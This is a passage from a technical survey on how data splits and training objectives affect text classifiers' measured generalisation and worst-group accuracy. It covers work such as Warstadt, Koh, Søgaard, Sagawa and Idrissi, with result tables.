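| Best network | Yes | 0.341 | 0.281 |
| Similar network, other word embeddings | Yes | 0.300 | 0.135 |
| Network trained only on real and fake sentences | No | 0.265 | 0.177 |
| Language-model probability with a cut-off | Cut-off only | 0.253 | 0.238 |
| Majority of five linguistics students | No | 0.695 | 0.815 |

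Every network trained on CoLA did worse on sentences from the new publications. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that the networks had specialised in the constructions in their training data. The students agreed with the labels more often on the new publications, which seems to support this conclusion, although they judged only 100 sentences from each group.

But the network in the third row was not trained on CoLA, so it could not have specialised in CoLA's training sentences, and its MCC still fell by 0.088, more than the best network's 0.060. Some of the drop must therefore come from the test sentences themselves and not from training on other publications. The best network's drop could also be noise, because the standard error of an MCC is roughly 0.04 with about 530 test sentences.

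A better test is to repeat the experiment with other publications held out. Warstadt and colleagues did this five times, each time randomly drawing publications to hold out until they had more than 750 sentences. They trained 20 classifiers on each split, and the table shows the averages.

| Division | Publications held out | Sentences held out | MCC, same publications | MCC, new publications | Gap |
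|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 1,049 | 0.348 | 0.223 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,139 | 0.357 | 0.195 | 0.162 |
| 2 | 6 | 853 | 0.319 | 0.188 | 0.131 |
| 3 | 3 | 1,237 | 0.333 | 0.284 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 3 | 789 | 0.243 | 0.267 | −0.024 |
| 5 | 3 | 1,539 | 0.349 | 0.285 | 0.064 |

The average gap over the five random divisions is 0.076, so the original division is harder than a typical random one. In division 4, the classifiers did slightly better on the new publications. Each held-out publication had a close counterpart in training: another article on comparatives, several other textbooks, and a dissertation on how words move within a sentence. This may explain the result, since holding out a publication does little to remove a topic that other publications also cover. A researcher who tried only one division could have found anything from a large loss to a small gain.

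### By author: reviewers absent from training

The task in the WILDS Amazon dataset is to predict a review's rating, one to five stars, from its text. Koh and colleagues assigned reviewers at random to training or test. They trained DistilBERT on 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people and tested it on 75 reviews by each of 1,334 other people. For comparison, they also tested it on 75 held-out reviews by each of 626 people from the training data.

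They calculated accuracy separately for each reviewer and reported the 10th percentile, the level that about 90% of reviewers exceed, alongside the average.

| Test reviewers | Average accuracy | 10th percentile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also in the training data | 74.7% | 57.3% | 17.4 points |
| Absent from the training data | 71.9% | 53.8% | 18.1 points |

The model lost 2.8 points on average when the reviewers were new, and 3.5 points at the 10th percentile. As in BREEDS, the random assignment should keep the source drop close to the target drop.

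The gap in accuracy between average and low-accuracy reviewers is much larger, and it hardly depends on whether the reviewers are new. For new reviewers, the 10th percentile is 18.1 points below the average. Random variation over 75 reviews accounts for 6.5 of those points, since it would put the 10th percentile at 65.4% even if the model were equally accurate on every new reviewer. The other 11.6 points reflect real differences between reviewers. Accuracy on individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%.

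Koh and colleagues suggest that some people may write reviews that give little sign of their rating. One reviewer in the dataset gave five stars to shoes while complaining that the colour "fades very quickly". More training data from other people would not make such a rating easy to predict. Uneven numbers of each star rating do not explain the low scores, because giving all five ratings equal weight in training lowered the 10th percentile to 52.0%.

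Koh and colleagues did not measure how much of the 18.1-point difference would remain after training on the low-scoring reviewers themselves, because that would require far more reviews from each of them. The nearest evidence is in the first row of the table, where the difference was still 17.4 points for reviewers whose other reviews were in the training data. This is weaker evidence than a model trained specifically for the low-scoring reviewers would provide, since each person supplied on average less than 0.1% of the training set.

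Koh and colleagues also describe a less demanding way to estimate the target drop than training a separate model on the new domain alone. The researcher trains a second model on the original training set with some examples replaced by ones from the new domain, keeping the total size the same, and tests both models on the same new data. On photographs of wheat fields, this raised accuracy from 49.6% to 63.3%. The method may understate the target drop because the second model has to fit both domains.

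New authors can cause a larger loss when they use their own vocabulary. In another WILDS task, a model completes Python code, and the split holds out whole software projects for testing. Accuracy on the names of classes and methods fell from 75.4% on familiar projects to 67.9% on new ones. Accuracy over all code fell less, from 74.5% to 69.6%, because punctuation and keywords are the same in every project.

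### By distance: long sentences and remote neighbourhoods

Many datasets don't record which publication or reviewer each text came from. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) tried two ways of splitting a dataset that need only the text. They then compared the scores from these splits with results on newly collected samples, which few studies of data splitting do.

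Their length-based split puts the longest 10% or so of the sentences in the test set, so every test sentence is longer than any in training. Their adversarial split tries to make the two sides as different as possible, as measured by the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance one would have to move the points of one collection to turn it into the other:

W(P, Q) = min_γ E_(x,y)∼γ ‖x − y‖

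Here γ ranges over all the ways of matching the points of P with those of Q. If three training sentences have 5, 8 and 11 words and three test sentences have 20, 23 and 26, the distance in length is 15 words. In practice each sentence is a point with many coordinates, and finding the split with the largest possible distance would take far too long. Søgaard and colleagues therefore used an approximation:

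1. Build an index of the distances between sentences.
2. Pick a centre for the test set at random.
3. Put the sentences nearest to this centre in the test set and use the rest for training and validation.
4. Repeat, and average the results over five runs.

The paper calls these worst-case splits, but the term is too strong because the centres are random and the reported score is the average over five of them, not the lowest.

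They tested seven tasks and measured most of them by error reduction. If the system scores p_s and a random baseline scores p_b, then

r = (p_s − p_b) / (1 − p_b)

If the baseline's accuracy is 50%, a model with 90% accuracy removes 80% of the baseline's error. The table shows r for six of the tasks. For headline writing, the baseline copies the article's first sentence.

| Task | Random | Longest sentences | Adversarial | New samples |
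|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Identify a word in the sentence | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detect two swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Write a headline | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predict an emoji | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Identify the topic of a headline | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

The seventh task, estimating translation quality, is scored by error, so lower is better. The error was 0.626 on random splits, 0.621 on long sentences, 0.711 on adversarial splits and 0.767 on new samples.

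Random splits overestimated the score on new samples in all seven tasks, the length-based split in five, and the adversarial split in four. The adversarial estimate was closer to that score than the random one in five of the seven tasks.

Holding out the longest texts raised scores on emoji and headline topics, possibly because longer texts contain more clues. For the two tasks about words in a sentence, Søgaard and colleagues also held out randomly chosen lengths instead of the longest, and scores stayed close to those on the standard split. This suggests that the classifiers had trouble with sentences longer than any in training, rather than with unfamiliar lengths in general. Holding out sentences with rare words lowered both scores, but by less than holding out the longest sentences did.

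The largest failure was on the swapped-words task, where a simple classifier used BERT's representation of each sentence. The classifier removed about 80% of the baseline's error on random splits but only 45% on new samples. With a baseline accuracy of 50%, this means accuracy fell from about 90% to 72.5%. No split of the original data came close to predicting this drop.

Søgaard and colleagues call the new samples in-domain because they come from similar kinds of sources, though some readers would call this a domain shift. The original sentences for the swapped-word task come from the Toronto Book Corpus, which consists largely of recent novels, and the new ones come from Project Gutenberg, whose books are mostly old enough to be out of copyright. Older prose has less familiar word order, which would matter a great deal when detecting swapped words. For part-of-speech tagging, the tagger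 trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, and the new samples are news from the Xinhua agency. A simple classifier could tell the new sample from the original development data with 69% accuracy, compared with 64% for two parts of the original data, so the vocabulary had not changed much. But different annotators may have tagged the Xinhua text differently.

A random split can also lead a developer to pick the wrong system. When Søgaard and colleagues removed the part-of-speech tagger's last layer, which takes neighbouring tags into account, its score on random splits fell from 0.962 to 0.952, but its score on the new sample rose from 0.927 to 0.930.

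Dates are another way to split text, and several of the new samples were later than the training data. Søgaard and colleagues trained one model to write headlines using articles from 1994 to 1998 and another using articles from 1999 to 2003, then tested both on articles from 2004. Copying the first sentence of each article scored 0.110 on a measure of overlap with the real headline. The model trained on the later articles scored 0.208 and the other scored 0.161, so training on text five years older lost about half of the improvement over copying. One cause was that newspapers had increasingly dropped the full stops from "U.S.", while the model trained on the earlier articles still tended to include them.

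### By the model's own representations

Sentence length and the distance between sentences may not reflect which examples are difficult for a classifier. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, used a fine-tuned model to identify similar examples in two hate-speech datasets. One has 22,317 Reddit comments, 23.5% of them hateful. The other, HateXplain, has 20,148 Twitter and Gab posts labelled "hateful", "offensive" or "normal".

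The researchers first set aside 10% of the data as an independent test set. They fine-tuned a model to detect hate speech and recorded the list of numbers that its final layer produced for each remaining post. In some versions, they compressed this list to as few as 10 numbers. They then grouped similar posts with k-means, a method that places k centres and assigns each post to the nearest.

They divided the clusters between training and test in two ways. Both kept the class proportions equal on the two sides and put 10% of the posts in the test set. SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT looks for any combination of clusters that adds up to the right numbers:

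1. Calculate how many posts of each class the test set needs.
2. For each k from 3 to 50, find the combination of whole clusters that comes closest to those numbers.
3. Keep the closest match, preferring a smaller k.
4. If posts are still missing, take them from another cluster chosen at random.

Suppose the test set must contain 20 hateful and 80 harmless posts. If cluster A has 12 hateful and 30 harmless posts and cluster B has 8 and 50, together they give exactly those numbers. A and B do not have to be similar.

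CLOSEST-SPLIT instead removes one connected region from training:

1. Find the cluster whose centre is farthest from all the others. If it is too big for the test set, take the next farthest.
2. Add the nearest clusters for as long as they fit.
3. Fill the remaining places with individual posts close to the centres already in the test set.
4. Repeat for each k from 3 to 50 and keep the version that needed the fewest individual posts.

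Züfle and colleagues tested BERT-base, a smaller BERT, RoBERTa-base and HateBERT, which is BERT further pretrained on abusive Reddit comments. On the Reddit data, all four had an F1 of about 82 for the hateful class with random splits, but mostly between 0 and 25 with CLOSEST-SPLIT. On HateXplain, CLOSEST-SPLIT lowered the average F1 over the three classes by about 36 points, from the usual 60–66 to the level of random guessing or below. A score can fall below guessing when the model never predicts one of the classes. SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT also caused large drops, but they varied a lot with the random start of the clustering.

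Models trained on the CLOSEST-SPLIT training data had still learned the task, since they did about as well on HateXplain's independent test set as models trained on random splits. A developer with only that test set would not have noticed a problem. A split made with one model was also difficult for the other three, though usually a little less so than for the model used to make it. One split can therefore be used to compare several models, at least when they are as closely related as these four.

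No simple property of the text explained the drops on both datasets. On HateXplain, the drop was smaller when the training and test posts had more words in common (a correlation of −0.51) and larger when the test posts contained more rare words (0.44). Neither correlation was significant on Reddit, where the drop was larger when more categories of hate keywords were under-represented in training (0.47). The balance between Twitter and Gab posts and the number of under-represented target communities hardly mattered, so splitting HateXplain by platform or target would probably not have revealed the problem.

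It is less clear whether the collapse is a failure to generalise. Fine-tuning pushes the classes apart in the model's representations, but CLOSEST-SPLIT needs a region that contains every class in the usual proportions. Where hateful and harmless posts still lie close together, the model probably had trouble separating them even when it had their labels. In a plot of RoBERTa's representations, the test posts lie between the hateful and normal regions, which is consistent with this explanation. Some of these posts may be ambiguous or mislabelled, which would make them hard to classify whatever the training data. Clusters from models that had only been pretrained did not give comparably hard splits, so the method also depends on fine-tuning.

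A target-drop comparison, which trains a second model on other posts from the same region, would help, but Züfle and colleagues did not run one. They warn that their splits probably underestimate performance in real use, and they recommend the splits for research, not for predicting that performance.

### Can a harder split give a worse estimate?

Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, tested the case for adversarial splits on a different task, dividing words into meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s". They used four kinds of model and 19 languages from 10 families, including 10 indigenous or endangered languages.

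For each language, they first set aside between 10% and 50% of the words as new data, either at random or adversarially. They then split the remaining words into 90% for training and 10% for evaluation, again using both methods. An evaluation score is good if it is close to the same model's score on the new data. The table shows the average F1 of their best model, a conditional random field, which labels each letter of a word while taking the preceding label into account.

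| New data | Split of the remaining words | F1 on evaluation set | F1 on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 80 | 80 |
| Random | Adversarial | 76 | 79 |
| Adversarial | Random | 80 | 65 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 67 | 59 |

Random splits gave the better estimate of performance on random new data, and adversarial splits gave the better estimate on adversarial new data. The same was true for the other three models. The result for random data is almost guaranteed, because two random samples of the same words have the same distribution. The adversarial result is more informative, but the evaluation score was still 8 points too high, so a difficult split can still overestimate performance.

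The adversarial split also produced worse models, with an F1 of 59 on adversarial new data compared with 65 after a random split. The adversarial split removes a whole kind of word from training, so the model cannot learn from those words. A developer can avoid this loss in performance by using the adversarial split only for evaluation and then training the final model on all the data.

Random splits were also slightly better at predicting how the four models would rank. With adversarial new data, the ranking stayed the same in 78.7% of cases after a random split and 75.8% after an adversarial one. This contrasts with the part-of-speech example, where a random split favoured the wrong tagger. But in Liu and Dorr's experiment one model was far ahead of the others, which makes the ranking easier to predict, and they counted the two most common rankings as the same. They do not extend their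 conclusions to other tasks.

Liu and Dorr disagree with Søgaard and colleagues largely because the two groups used different kinds of new data. Liu and Dorr took theirs from the original dataset because they had no second source for these languages, while Søgaard and colleagues took theirs from other sources or later dates. The best split therefore depends on the text that the classifier will be used on.

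| Split | What the score estimates | What training and test still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Accuracy on more text from the same authors, sources and period | Almost everything |
| By source | Accuracy on another source of the same general kind | Often topics and labelling conventions |
| By author | Accuracy on new users of the same service | Products, website and period |
| By length or distance | Accuracy on a kind of text that is rare or absent in training | Original sources and labelling procedure |
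| By the model's representations | Accuracy in a region where similar models do very badly | Platforms, annotators and filtering keywords |

A company that adds new customers every week would learn most from a split by author. If it planned to use the classifier on a different website, that split would probably give too high a score, because every review in the test set would come from the old site. Søgaard and colleagues recommend testing on several independently collected test sets, or on several biased splits when new data are not available.

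## The same groups in different proportions

A harder split removes a kind of text from the training data, but a classifier can also fail on a group that the training data includes, because the group is rare there or because its defining attribute usually appears with a different label. Researchers who study such failures usually define a group by both a label and an attribute, such as "toxic comments that mention Muslims".

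A classifier could be 80% accurate both on comments that mention Muslims and on comments that mention men, yet its errors could be mostly harmless comments flagged as toxic in the first case and mostly toxic comments missed in the second. To detect such differences, Koh and colleagues pair each of eight identities in CivilComments with each of the two labels, which gives 16 groups. The identities are those a comment mentions, not those of its writer. The groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities, and a comment that mentions none belongs to no group.

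### Mentions of identities in CivilComments

Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on 269,038 comments with standard training. The model labelled 92.2% of the test comments correctly, but only 56.0% of those in the group where it was least accurate.

Worst-group accuracy is a noisy measure. The smallest group has 520 test comments, so an accuracy of 57% has a standard error of about 2 points. Taking the lowest of 16 estimates also tends to pick out groups that scored low by chance, especially in a small sample. This may be one reason the same models had a worst-group accuracy of only 50.5% on the validation data (the examples used to choose settings), which is a third the size of the test data.

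The model did worse on toxic comments, which are a minority. When Koh and colleagues sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2% and average accuracy fell to 89.8%. The table shows accuracy by group for a similar method that also balances only the labels. The second column comes from the test set's group sizes.

| Identity mentioned | Share of comments that are toxic | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
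|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |
| Female | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Other religions | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Male | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Muslim | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| White | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| Black | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |

The more often comments about an identity are toxic, the more often the classifier flags harmless ones. The rarity of harmless comments explains much less. The classifier correctly labels 87.4% of the harmless comments about "Other religions", the smallest such group in the test set (2,980 comments), but only 73.4% of those about "White", a group almost twice as large (5,723). The proportions of toxic comments are similar in the training data, so the classifier has probably learned to treat mentions of some identities as evidence of toxicity.

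Comments about race may also be harder to judge, or their labels less consistent. A target-drop comparison would help settle this, but Koh and colleagues had too few comments to train a separate model for each group. They tried four methods that also separated comments mentioning Black people from the rest. Worst-group accuracy did not really improve, staying between 65.6% and 70.0%. Small gains for the Black groups came with losses on other groups, such as harmless comments mentioning LGBTQ people.

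### Negation words in MultiNLI

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided MultiNLI into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A program can find these words, so assigning the groups requires no extra annotation. The table gives the number of training pairs in each group.

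| Label | No negation word | Negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |

Each label covers a third of the data, but 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions. After training for 20 passes over the data, BERT scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group.

### Three training objectives

Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the network gives the right label a lower probability. Let L_g be the average loss in group g, n_g the number of training examples in that group, n the total and m the number of groups. Three objectives differ only in how they combine the group losses:

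average loss: minimise Σ_g (n_g/n) · L_g

group-balanced loss: minimise (1/m) · Σ_g L_g

worst-group loss: minimise max_g L_g

Standard training minimises the average loss, so "entailment with a negation word" counts for 0.7% of the total. The group-balanced loss raises its share to a sixth. A developer can balance the groups by weighting each example's loss, sampling every group equally often, or discarding examples until all groups are the same size.

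The worst-group objective puts the weight on whichever group currently has the highest loss, while balancing gives a rare group a fixed sixth of the training even if the network already classifies it well. The worst-group loss is also an upper limit on the loss on any test set made up of these groups, because a weighted average of group losses can't exceed the highest one.

Sagawa and colleagues call this objective group DRO, for distributionally robust optimisation. Their algorithm keeps a weight q_g for every group and repeats four steps:

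1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small constant.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose the six MultiNLI groups each start with a weight of 1/6, or 0.167, and η is 0.1. The algorithm draws a pair from "entailment with a negation word", and the network gives the right label a probability of 13.5%, which is a loss of 2.0. The group's weight becomes 0.167 × e^0.2 = 0.204. The weights now add up to 1.037, so they are rescaled to sum to 1, which gives 0.196 for this group and 0.161 for each of the others. If this group's loss stayed at 2.0 and the other groups' losses stayed at 0.2, its weight would reach 0.88 once the algorithm had drawn every group 20 times. In practice,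 the loss should fall as the group gains weight, and another group may then have the largest weight.

A developer could instead look for the right fixed weights. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights exist if the loss is convex (roughly, if its graph is bowl-shaped), but neural networks do not have convex losses. In the paper's counterexample with two data points, a compromise solution has a worst loss of 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights gives a solution with a worst loss of 1.0. Even where good weights exist, finding them amounts to solving the worst-group problem.

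### Why the weights can stop mattering

A large network can fit every training example. Its loss is then close to zero in every group, so the average, balanced average and maximum losses are too, and the three objectives no longer favour different networks. The table shows the effect on BERT on MultiNLI.

| Training | Worst group, training data | Average, test data | Worst group, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
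| Average loss, 20 passes | 99.9% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, 20 passes | 99.0% | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Average loss, 3 passes | 78.6% | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, 3 passes | 83.3% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

After 20 passes over the training data, the network made almost no training errors, so group DRO had few to shift between groups. After three passes, the network could not yet fit all the training examples, so the objective determined which ones it got wrong. At that point, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by almost 12 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points.

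Sagawa and colleagues conclude that, with early stopping, good worst-group test accuracy depends on good worst-group training accuracy. Their MultiNLI results support this only in part, because worst-group training accuracy rose by less than 5 points. The gap between worst-group training and test accuracy also shrank, from 12.6 points to 5.6, though the worst group may differ between the two.

Early stopping is a form of regularisation, a general term for limits on how closely a network can fit its training data. Another form, the L2 penalty, adds to the loss an amount that grows with the size of the network's weights. The penalty did not help BERT, but it had a large effect on Waterbirds, where 95% of waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land. With a strong penalty, group DRO's worst-group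 accuracy rose from 76.9% to 84.6%, but standard training's fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. A network that minimises average loss and cannot fit every example will fit the rare groups poorly, with little effect on average accuracy, which fell from 97.3% to 95.7% under standard training.

Small groups also have larger gaps between training and test accuracy. On Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so the algorithm gives the small group more weight. The best adjustment raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy by about 3 points.

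Other researchers found the same problem with fixed weights. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) varied the relative weights of two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights mattered early in training, but for most ratios their effect disappeared by the end. An L2 penalty restored part of the effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated these experiments and got consistent results.

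*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses artificial data to show how a network can fit a rare group perfectly and still fail on new examples from it. Each example has a reliable feature, a shortcut that the network learns faster, and 1,200 features of pure noise. A network trained in the standard way used the shortcut for the majority and memorised the exceptions by their noise, which is useless for new examples. Discarding majority examples until the groups were equal in size removed the link between shortcut and label, and the network used the reliable feature. Reweighting also worked, but only if training stopped at the right moment.

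*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar contrast on two image datasets. In networks large enough to fit all the training data, discarding majority examples gave low error on the minority, but giving the minority more weight did not.

### How far plain balancing goes

Idrissi and colleagues compared group DRO with simpler methods on two text and two image datasets. They used BERT for text and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for images. The task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. The "train twice" method trains one network briefly, then trains another with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

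| Method | Group labels in training | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 67.6% | 61.3% | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Train twice | No | 67.5% | 67.8% | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| Sample labels equally | No | 68.0% | 67.5% | 86.1% | 82.9% |
| Discard to equalise labels | No | 64.9% | 51.2% | 82.4% | 79.9% |
| Sample groups equally | Yes | 69.6% | 72.0% | 87.6% | 84.3% |
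| Discard to equalise groups | Yes | 68.9% | 71.8% | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 78.0% | 69.9% | 87.1% | 86.9% |

Discarding data to make the groups equal in size leaves 9,126 of the 206,175 MultiNLI pairs. BERT did slightly better on its worst group when trained on this 4% of the data than on all of it. On CivilComments, discarding data to equalise only the labels lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 points, while sampling the labels equally raised it by 6 points. Equal sampling barely helped on MultiNLI, whose labels were already balanced.

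Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suspect this is because negation words are useful in only a small proportion of the pairs (they appear in 7%). Equal groups are evidently not always the best mixture. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026), which studies how group proportions in the training data affect results, also cites earlier evidence of this.

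The most surprising result may be in the first row, where standard training reached 85.5% on the worst Waterbirds group. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% or 63.7%, depending on tuning, and Kumar reported 57.3% in 2026. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The best alternative then beat standard training by only 3.6 points. On MultiNLI, their result for standard training was within 2 points of Sagawa and colleagues', so tuning seems to matter more on the image datasets. A new method can easily show a large improvement on Waterbirds if it is compared with a poorly tuned baseline.

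Choosing the model this way requires group labels for the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell from 73.5% to 57.9% for standard training and from 80.5% to 65.6% for group DRO. Standard training that used group labels only to choose the model (73.5%) therefore did better than group DRO that used them only for training (65.6%). If a developer can label the groups in only part of the data, the validation set is the better place to start.

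### Retraining only the last layer

Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their networks on new subtypes. A developer can also counter a shortcut by retraining only the last layer, using a small held-out set in which the groups are equally represented. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) argues that this is enough.

*UNMASK* (2026), which searches for shortcuts in text classifiers and compares ways of removing them, tested this method on BERT and RoBERTa. On CivilComments, the method had the highest worst-group accuracy of those compared, at 71.8% for BERT and 72.1% for RoBERTa. On natural language inference, it was no better than standard training. *UNMASK* attributes this to the relevant patterns of sentence structure being spread across three labels, which a new last layer on frozen features cannot reweight. A method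 that retrains more of the network might do better, and the best one in the paper raised RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS from 74.5% to 78.6%.

Equal sampling of groups had already reached 72.0% with BERT in 2021, so five years of new methods seem to have added very little on CivilComments. The comparison is rough because papers define the groups differently. *UNMASK* uses all 16, while *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) also reports a version with four, defined only by the label and whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities. Merging groups can hide low accuracy on one of them. In the table of identities above, average accuracy on harmless comments is about 86%, counting a comment once for each identity it mentions, but accuracy on harmless comments that mention Black people is 72%.

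These recent papers still fine-tune models of BERT's generation. They leave open whether a much larger language model has the same weak groups.

### Twelve datasets and twenty methods

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models to find out when such methods help. They start from Bayes' rule. Let y be the label, c the content that really determines it, and a an attribute such as a negation word. Then

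P(y | c, a) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] · [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] · P(y)

The middle factor measures how much more common the attribute is with this label than in general. If we ignore the content of the pairs, the factor for contradiction in MultiNLI is 2.28, because 16.3% of contradictions contain a negation word, compared with 7.1% of all pairs. Multiplying this by the label's share of one third gives 76%, the share of training pairs with a negation word that are contradictions. For entailment, the factor is 0.31 and the result is 10%. In a set with equal groups, the factor is 1 for every label, so negation words carry no information about the label.

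Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of shift. An attribute can predict the label (a shortcut), some attributes can be rare, some labels can be rare, or an attribute can be missing from the training data. The table shows six of the 12 datasets, including MIMICNotes, where the task is to predict from clinical notes whether a patient will die.

| Dataset | Type | Smallest training group | Kinds of shift |
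|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Text | 1,521 (0.7%) | Rare attributes |
| CivilComments | Text | 1,003 (0.7%) | Rare attributes, rare labels |
| MIMICNotes | Text | 676 (4.2%) | Rare labels |
| Waterbirds | Images | 56 (1.2%) | Shortcut, rare attributes, rare labels |
| CelebA | Images | 1,387 (0.9%) | Shortcut, rare labels |
| Living-17 | Images | None | Attributes missing from training |

None of the text datasets counts as a shortcut dataset here, although Sagawa and colleagues chose MultiNLI for its shortcut. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a negation word is strong evidence for a label when it appears, but it appears too rarely to help much in predicting labels across the whole dataset. In Waterbirds, the shortcut is the background, which every photograph has.

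The 20 methods improved worst-group accuracy under some kinds of shift but not others. A method that does well on Waterbirds may therefore not help a text classifier, and Idrissi and colleagues' results on MultiNLI and Waterbirds suggest the same.

Yang and colleagues also found that better worst-group accuracy can come with worse results on other measures, such as precision. Precision can be low even where accuracy is high, as in the identity table for CivilComments. The classifier is 92.6% accurate on harmless comments that mention Christians, the highest accuracy in the table. But toxic comments that mention Christians are so rare that about half of the comments it flags in this category are harmless. Multiplying the accuracies by the group sizes gives roughly 870 toxic comments flagged and 900 harmless ones.

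### When nobody has labelled the groups

Developers often know only a comment's toxicity label. Yang and colleagues found that, without group labels, choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst label works surprisingly well. This should help most when the worst group belongs to a label on which the model has low overall accuracy, as with toxic comments.

Other methods try to replace the missing groups during training. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) trains a second model to represent the mixture of texts on which the classifier does worst, and trains the classifier against it. *ProME* (2026) constructs substitute groups from the training data but still uses real group labels in the validation data to choose a model. *UNMASK* searches for suspicious features of the text, and its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 3.65 points higher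 than with the best simpler search tested.

Group DRO can work with approximate groups. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues gave it the attribute "wearing lipstick" instead of sex, along with four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the real groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right attribute and 37.8% with standard training. Dividing the data more finely does not always help, though. On CivilComments, Koh and colleagues tried 512 groups, one for every combination of label and identities, and got results similar to those from grouping by label alone.

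A developer may also know only some of the relevant groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* tests this case by leaving relevant groups out of the information used to choose a model. It reports that its method, which limits how fine-tuning can change the network, improved worst-group accuracy whether the developer knew all, some or none of the groups.

### When the test group was absent from training

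A group with no training examples has no training loss, so it appears in none of the three objectives. Balancing cannot sample it, and group DRO limits the loss only for mixtures of the training groups. The group may not exist yet during training. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* gives the example of a pandemic, where a model that developers optimised for the groups most at risk early on could fail on groups that emerged later.

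*Change is Hard* includes three datasets with attributes missing from training, but all three contain images. A researcher could run a similar test on text by removing every comment that mentions one identity from the CivilComments fine-tuning data, then testing on those comments. Accuracy on the harmless ones might even rise, because the model would no longer be fine-tuned on examples that link the identity to toxicity. If accuracy did not rise, the link would probably come from pretraining or from similar words in other comments, and changing the group proportions in the fine-tuning data would be unlikely to remove it.

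## Pooled sources in which the source predicts the label

A group can be missing from the training data because of how a developer assembled the data. A developer building a classifier for one source may have no examples of certain classes from that source and take them from another. Every class then has examples, but an example's source predicts its label, and the classifier can use the source as a shortcut.

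### Coloured digits

Banatt, Rajendran and Packer (2023), in *Target Domain Data induces Negative Transfer in Mixed Domain Training*, a preprint on image classification, show how much damage this can do. They coloured half of the pictures in a standard collection of handwritten digits red and the other half green. They wanted to recognise green digits when the only pictures of 5 to 9 available for training were red.

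| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Green 5–9 | Green 5–9 | 97.4% |
| Red 5–9 | Green 5–9 | 97.2% |
| Red 5–9 and green 0–4 | Green 5–9 | 0.0% |
| Red 5–9 and green 0–4 | Green 0–4 | 98.1% |
| Red 0–9 | Green 0–9 | 96.2% |
| Red 5–9 and green 0–4 | Green 0–9 | 49.8% |

A network trained only on red digits did almost as well on green digits as a network trained on green ones. Adding green pictures of 0 to 4 to the red training data reduced accuracy on green pictures of 5 to 9 from 97.2% to zero, even though it brought the training data closer to the test data in colour and left the training pictures of 5 to 9 unchanged.

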